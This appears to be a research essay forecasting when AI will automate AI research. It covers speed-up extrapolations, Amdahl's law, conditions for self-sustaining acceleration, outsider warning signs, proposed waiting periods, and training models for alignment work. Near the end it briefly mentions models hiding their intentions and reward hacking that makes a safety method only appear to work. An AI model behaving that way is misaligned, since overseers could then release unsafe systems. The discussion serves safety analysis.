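In its August update, the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to forecast the Automated Coder. If AI makes a programmer *u* times as fast, the method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up required − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. Reaching the required speed-up would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. With the fourfold speed-up from an Anthropic staff survey and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date is about May 2027. With a current speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, and the original doubling time, it is the spring of 2030. The forecast therefore varies by about three years, mostly because of uncertainty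 about how much AI helps today.

The group's larger model is also sensitive to its parameters. In February, METR criticised it for having 33 of them, compared with eight in METR's simpler version. One parameter controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and changing it could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In its August update, the group responded to this kind of problem by giving most weight to the programming speed-up instead of the time horizon.

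The forecasts have also shifted both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In November 2026, the group concluded from METR's review that AI was already speeding up progress a great deal. Even the group's most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

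METR's estimate may be too high. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once one includes the growth in computation for experiments. If METR is right that progress is now 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would have made it less than 1.45 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. The dates in their November forecast would probably be later, but the order would stay the same because it follows from the definitions.

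Most of the methods that Lifland and colleagues tried gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic and extrapolate from a recent burst of progress. One extrapolates from the shares of research that Claude performs at each level of automation, which, as explained earlier, are a poor guide to how fast its ability improves.

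### Signs that could reveal the order in advance

An outsider who wants to know which ability will come next can either look for signs of what developers are training models to do or test what their models can do. Signs of training appear earlier but are weaker evidence of what the models will be able to do.

| Sign | What it could reveal | When outsiders see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
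| Job advertisements | Skills a company wants to train | Often before the environments exist | Each describes one job, and companies can recruit privately |
| Public bounties for environments | The exact tasks, grading rules and price | Before the training | Companies can keep their most valuable tasks out of them |
| Environment contracts | Spending on each field | Months later in the press, or never | Totals rarely show the field, and in-house work is missing |
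| New benchmarks | What released models can do | After the training | Internal models may be well ahead |
| Outside reviews of developers | What unreleased models can do | Months after the training | The developer can remove evidence |

The most detailed early sign would be a bounty, in which a company pays anyone who builds an environment to a published specification. A series of bounties for environments about training-run faults, for instance, would show that the company considers skill in dealing with such faults both trainable and scarce. It would not show how much the company trained models on the finished environments.

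A public sign that a developer trains heavily on research is stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer does this training. If 30% of developers that do it advertise it, and 10% of the others advertise it too, an advertisement raises the chance to 75%, while no advertisement lowers it only to 44%. These numbers are invented, but silence is weak evidence whenever most developers stay silent whether or not they train heavily on research.

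These signs are weakened further by transfer, since training on one kind of task can improve performance on another. A large purchase of coding environments could improve research engineering more than a small purchase of research environments would. An observer who counted only the tasks labelled as research would then predict the wrong order of abilities, even with complete contract records.

Benchmarks measure the ability itself, but developers use their models before releasing them. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The delay later grew. The Indian Express reports that METR's November review covered three newer models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released.

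Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. The faster trend is clear only when its internal models are included, so an outsider would have missed it even with perfect benchmarks.

Access to a developer's data helps, but the public learns the results late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If time horizons double every four months, newer models could handle tasks nearly twice as long by then.

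Evaluators could measure the order more directly by giving each new model research tasks and office tasks that take skilled people equally long. If a developer's models first complete half of the research tasks in March and half of the office tasks in September, research skill leads by six months. The tasks would have to include open-ended research and long office projects, because short, verifiable tasks would leave out the abilities that people disagree about most. Evaluators would also need access to unreleased models. To determine whether targeted environments had produced the lead, they would need the developer to disclose what it had trained the models on.

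## How much faster AI development becomes if research skill leads

By late 2026, AI was speeding up some parts of AI research far more than others. As with a faster kernel in a training run, a large gain in one part speeds up the whole project by much less. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is the share of the time that the faster part used to take and *s* is how many times as fast it has become.

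If AI made one kind of research work 52 times as fast, a project that spent 20% of its time on that work would become about 1.24 times as fast, and one that spent 50% would become about 1.96 times as fast. The 52 comes from Anthropic's training-code task, where it measures how much faster the finished code runs, so using it for the speed of the work is generous.

| Share of the project | Part becomes 4 times as fast | Part becomes 52 times as fast | Part becomes instant |
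|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 4.64 | 5.00 |

Making half of the work four times faster saves more time than making a fifth of it instant. A developer that wants faster research therefore gains little from more training on tasks its models already do quickly. Environments for work that still takes people a long time would help much more.

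Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a fixed amount of work. In practice, people do more of whatever has become easier, so the real benefit can exceed the formula's answer, but the extra work is usually worth less than the work they would have done anyway. At OpenAI, according to Naam, researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each, and engineers wrote about 7 times as many lines of code. Experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold compared with the 2025 average.

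Compute may limit how many experiments researchers can run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If the GPUs are already busy, a researcher who gets code ten times as quickly will spend more time waiting for results. Faster kernels and training code ease this limit directly. If every experiment needs 20% less compute, the same GPUs can run 25% more experiments.

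### The feedback loop

The gain could grow over time, because a better model can help build the next one. But ideas also get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites research by Bloom and others, who found that research effort rose across a range of industries while its productivity fell. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can still speed up if total effort grows faster than the difficulty. It sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement, which requires each system in a sequence to help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

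Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it in many ways. They ask instead when AI progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same.

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. By one measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If efficiency doubles again, it must then gain twice as much each year in absolute terms to keep growing by the same percentage. If better algorithms and models more than double the yearly gain, growth speeds up. If they raise it by less, growth slows down unless the developer adds people or compute.

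The general condition is

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1,

where each letter is the percentage effect of a 1% change:

- *a* is the effect of higher efficiency on the rate of discovery, if the models helping with the research stay the same.
- *b* is the effect of more capable models on the rate of discovery.
- *c* is the effect of higher efficiency on how capable the models are.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, so growth has depended on ever more research effort. AI research also has the loop through better models. If *a* were 0.4, for example, *b* × *c* would have to exceed 0.6.

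The condition does not depend on how much of the research AI does. Even if AI did all of it, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. This contradicts a famous argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

### The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues

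To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × research gain from better models × model gain from efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year in the data used, so the return is set to 1. The third factor is based on Epoch AI's index of general ability, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

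The second factor is the least certain, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With the other two values fixed, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points make research twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so a 4.5-point improvement would make research about 1.5 times as productive, which is not enough.

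Even 9% is too high because of several simplifications in the paper. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not the model with the 16-point lead. A fourfold gain for researchers also raises total research effort less than fourfold, because experiments need compute as well as labour.

Other simplifications have the opposite effect. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If productivity doubled over the first eleven points and again over the last five, the recent gain would be about 15% per point.

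The return to research is also uncertain. The estimate of yearly tripling covers only pre-training, and the paper lists another estimate of tenfold a year for all of training. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Including that growth would raise the threshold again.

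The calculation therefore can't show whether the loop is strong enough, because the answer depends on which published estimate is used. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Naam's estimate

Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

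The choice of measure could explain much of this difference. Naam treats tokens and lines of code as intermediate steps and considers the 1.6-fold rise in experiments closer to useful research output. If research productivity had risen 1.6-fold over the same 16 points, instead of fourfold, the gain would be about 3% per point and the loop would be five times too weak.

But the 1.6-fold rise is a doubtful measure of what AI contributes. The baseline is 2025, when researchers were already using AI, so the figure leaves out earlier gains. OpenAI's additional computing power may also have made more experiments possible, and the figure doesn't measure whether the experiments were better chosen.

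Naam's other main evidence is how often OpenAI's agents fail. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without help only 86% of the time. If failures were independent and nobody corrected them, an agent with that success rate would complete ten tasks in a row 22% of the time. Agents can check their work and try again, so real projects should go better. The agents would also still save a lot of time if a person had to step in only occasionally.

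Naam accepts that models will become superhuman in areas where a program can check the work, and that AI will eventually improve itself without people. He doubts this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) also considers self-improvement real but does not expect it to cause a fast takeoff.

### The case that progress will keep accelerating

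Both calculations came before METR's November review, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the faster progress, but could not explain why it had lasted.

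Five days after the review, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its own threshold for a doubled pace of development. This was partly a forecast, because Anthropic based it on "what we expect from future models" as well as the overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In a system card from the previous day, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

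Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, has made the strongest case for further acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she starts with the doubled pace and works out how much AI must be helping researchers.

| Step in the argument | Required speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall progress | About 2 times |
| Progress in algorithms, because training compute grows no faster than before | 2 to 3 times |
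| Research labour, because experiments also need compute | 4 to 9 times |
| Research labour today, after months of using up the easier ideas | About 10 times |

For the third step, Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important. Progress then grows with the square root of labour, so the labour gain is the square of the gain in algorithms. The final figure is close to the 12-fold gain that some Anthropic staff reported informally, though METR gives those reports very little weight.

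The last step matters because hiring alone could not sustain the new pace. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI's help must keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. Cotra expects that help to grow by more than this requires, because each new model should speed up researchers further. She calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

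An older forecast, *From AGI to Superintelligence* in Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, went further. It describes a developer with more than 100,000 times its current number of researchers, all of them AI. Algorithmic progress rises from about half an order of magnitude a year to five or more, which is at least ten times as fast. That speed-up is far smaller than the increase in labour, so even this forecast includes steep diminishing returns.

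Both sides therefore agree that a gain in research labour produces a smaller gain in overall progress. They disagree about how much each new model adds to research, and whether that is enough to outweigh limited compute and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The answer depends heavily on how well labour can replace compute. The table shows what happens if research labour becomes ten times as productive and compute stays the same.

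| Relationship between labour and compute | Speed-up in research |
|---|---|
| Labour can fully replace additional experiments | 10 times |
| Both are equally important and partly replaceable, as Cotra assumes | 3.2 times |
| Labour takes half of each project's time and experiments the other half, as in Amdahl's law | 1.8 times |
| Each advance needs a fixed amount of compute, and the GPUs are already fully used | No gain |

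A researcher can replace some compute with thought, for example by designing a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one. No one knows how much compute can be replaced this way. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure it from past changes in prices was inconclusive. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs. If most future improvements are of this kind, AI could discover many of them, but the developer would not benefit until it had more computers.

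METR's finding doesn't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic's staff and compute kept growing during the year. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to speed up without that growth. METR's benchmark data could fit either a single, lasting doubling of the pace or the start of a continuing acceleration. Data on several more models, including the staff and compute used to develop each one, would help distinguish the two.

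### How long each round takes

Even a strong feedback loop takes time, because a developer has to train a model, test it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time. In many economic models of self-improvement, capability approaches infinity by a certain date. The paper shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

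Suppose the first round takes eight months and every later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into 16 months. But if no round can take less than a month, the rounds last eight, four, two and one months, and then one month each. If each monthly round made the models 1.5 times as capable, they would become about 130 times as capable in a year. That is extremely fast, but progress would never become infinite.

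Research engineering affects both parts of this example, because faster training code shortens a round and a better learning method makes each round more valuable. Large training runs, safety tests and new data centres limit how short a round can become.

### Efficiency before new ideas

If AI becomes good at optimising code before it can invent new methods, progress may come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model in which AI improves only one of two processes needed for training. If each process uses half the compute, making one of them 100 times as efficient cuts the total compute by just under half. Further work on that process then saves almost no compute until AI or people improve the other one.

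Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. A kernel that uses 50% of the hardware's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and to help less with designing new networks.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the low-hanging fruit, but people still have to pick the rest. METR's speedrun results are consistent with this, since the agents' gains soon tailed off.

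Efficiency gains can still lead to new ideas, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs. A team that can test twice as many ideas will find more good ones, even if people think of all of them. The benefit is smaller if the team has already tested its most promising ideas, and larger if a lack of compute had kept it from testing them.

An AI system might also discover a method that broadens its own abilities. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that lets a model learn from very little data during use. An agent might find such a method while trying to raise a narrow benchmark score, and the resulting models could then learn office work or law much faster. Progress in AI research could look narrow for some time and then spread quickly to other fields.

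### Fast progress in laboratories and slow change elsewhere

AI could advance quickly inside AI companies while most other work changes little. Cunningham and colleagues show this by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so that research can speed up even if progress on the broad ones doesn't.

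They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, because feedback in software, games and mathematics is fast and easy to get. It would still have large effects outside AI companies, such as new mathematical results or better software. But a law firm or a hospital might see little effect, especially if models still lacked the data to learn its work. In one survey they cite, nine out of ten business executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

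Slow change elsewhere would eventually hold back AI research too. Developers need money for computers, and much of it has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers. If new models were much better at research but hardly better at anything people pay for, revenue would grow more slowly than capability. Faster software, new mathematics and the promise of future models could bring in some of that money.

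The gap would also make progress harder for outsiders to see. A company with a small lead in research skill could gain a much larger lead in capability while its public products changed little. Governments that judged AI by its effect on ordinary jobs would get little warning.

### A waiting period for new models

The speed of recursive self-improvement depends partly on decisions by developers and governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He wants legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

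According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic no longer lets a new model that advances the frontier work on future models during its first 14 days. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it.

A fixed wait has the largest proportional effect when the loop is fastest. If a round takes four months (about 120 days), a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. If AI cuts the round to 30 days, the same wait makes it four times as long. The 14-day rule would add 12% to the 120-day round and 47% to the 30-day round. The real delay would be smaller, because the developer could still use its previous model for research during the wait.

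A company that waits alone also gives its competitors time to catch up. Amodei describes a separate six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run as "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that a law would concentrate power in the regulator, and that companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules aimed at them.

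### What developers could report

Governments would find it easier to decide whether a speed limit is necessary if developers published better data. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would need to estimate the strength of the loop, including:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing at each company;
- how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and AI agents;
- what share of technical advances comes from AI.

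Researchers have found no public data on how much developers spend on running AI agents for research. Companies could test how well labour replaces compute by randomly assigning teams different amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling both would help but doubling either alone would barely help, compute will limit what AI researchers can achieve.

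Developers could also report the share of training that goes to research environments, measured in both attempts and compute. This would show whether they were deliberately making models better at research, which the figures above do not show.

Anthropic removed METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. That is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a much weaker one for withholding broad totals. A competitor could copy little from learning that agents used 20% of a research budget. Where more detail is needed, a developer could show it to an outside evaluator who publishes only the conclusions, although METR's review shows that such conclusions are hard for others to check.

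### Training models for alignment research

Developers could also train models for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If AI speeds up alignment research as much as other AI research, safety methods have a better chance of keeping pace with new models.

Anthropic's project on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, described earlier, tested AI agents as alignment researchers. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

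The two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model could reach, while the agents closed 97%. If those scores were 60% and 80%, the researchers' result would be about 64.6% and the agents' about 79.4%. The agents cost about $22.50 per hour of running time.

Even though the agents had a clear score to aim at, their method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Many alignment questions have no such score. For example, nobody has a reliable test for whether a very capable model is hiding its intentions. Reward hacking would also be more dangerous in alignment research than in kernel writing, because a developer could trust a safety method that only appeared to work and release an unsafe model.

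A further objection is that alignment and capability research need largely the same skills. Anthropic's agents had to form hypotheses, write training code, run experiments and interpret the results, as they would to make a model more capable. Results can also serve both purposes, since a better way to supervise a strong model makes it safer and more useful to customers.

Suppose training in alignment environments adds 10 points to a model's skill at alignment research and 8 points to its skill at capability research. The model's alignment skill then gains only 2 points relative to its capability skill, and AI development becomes faster overall. Developers could measure how much alignment training improves capability research by training a small model on alignment tasks and testing it on both kinds of research.

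If most of the skill transfers, what developers use their models for matters more than what they train them on. A company that raised the share of its agents' time spent on alignment from 10% to 30% would triple that work and cut the time for everything else by only 22%. The exemption in Anthropic's waiting period works this way by letting safety researchers use the new model first. The exemption depends on the company classifying projects honestly, which is difficult when a faster training method could count as either safety work or other work.

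### Holding back some research environments

A developer that wanted to slow the loop could decide not to train its models on some research tasks. Leaving out kernel writing would probably achieve little, since kernels are a small part of the work and can only be improved so much. Amdahl's law suggests that holding back environments for the slowest remaining parts, such as inventing methods and judging unclear results, would have more effect, because people no longer limit the pace once AI can do those.

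But withholding these environments would also slow alignment research, which needs the same judgement. General coding environments would still improve research engineering, and a competitor could build or buy the missing environments for a tiny part of its budget. Withholding them would therefore work best if the leading developers agreed to it and outside evaluators could inspect what each company trained its models on.
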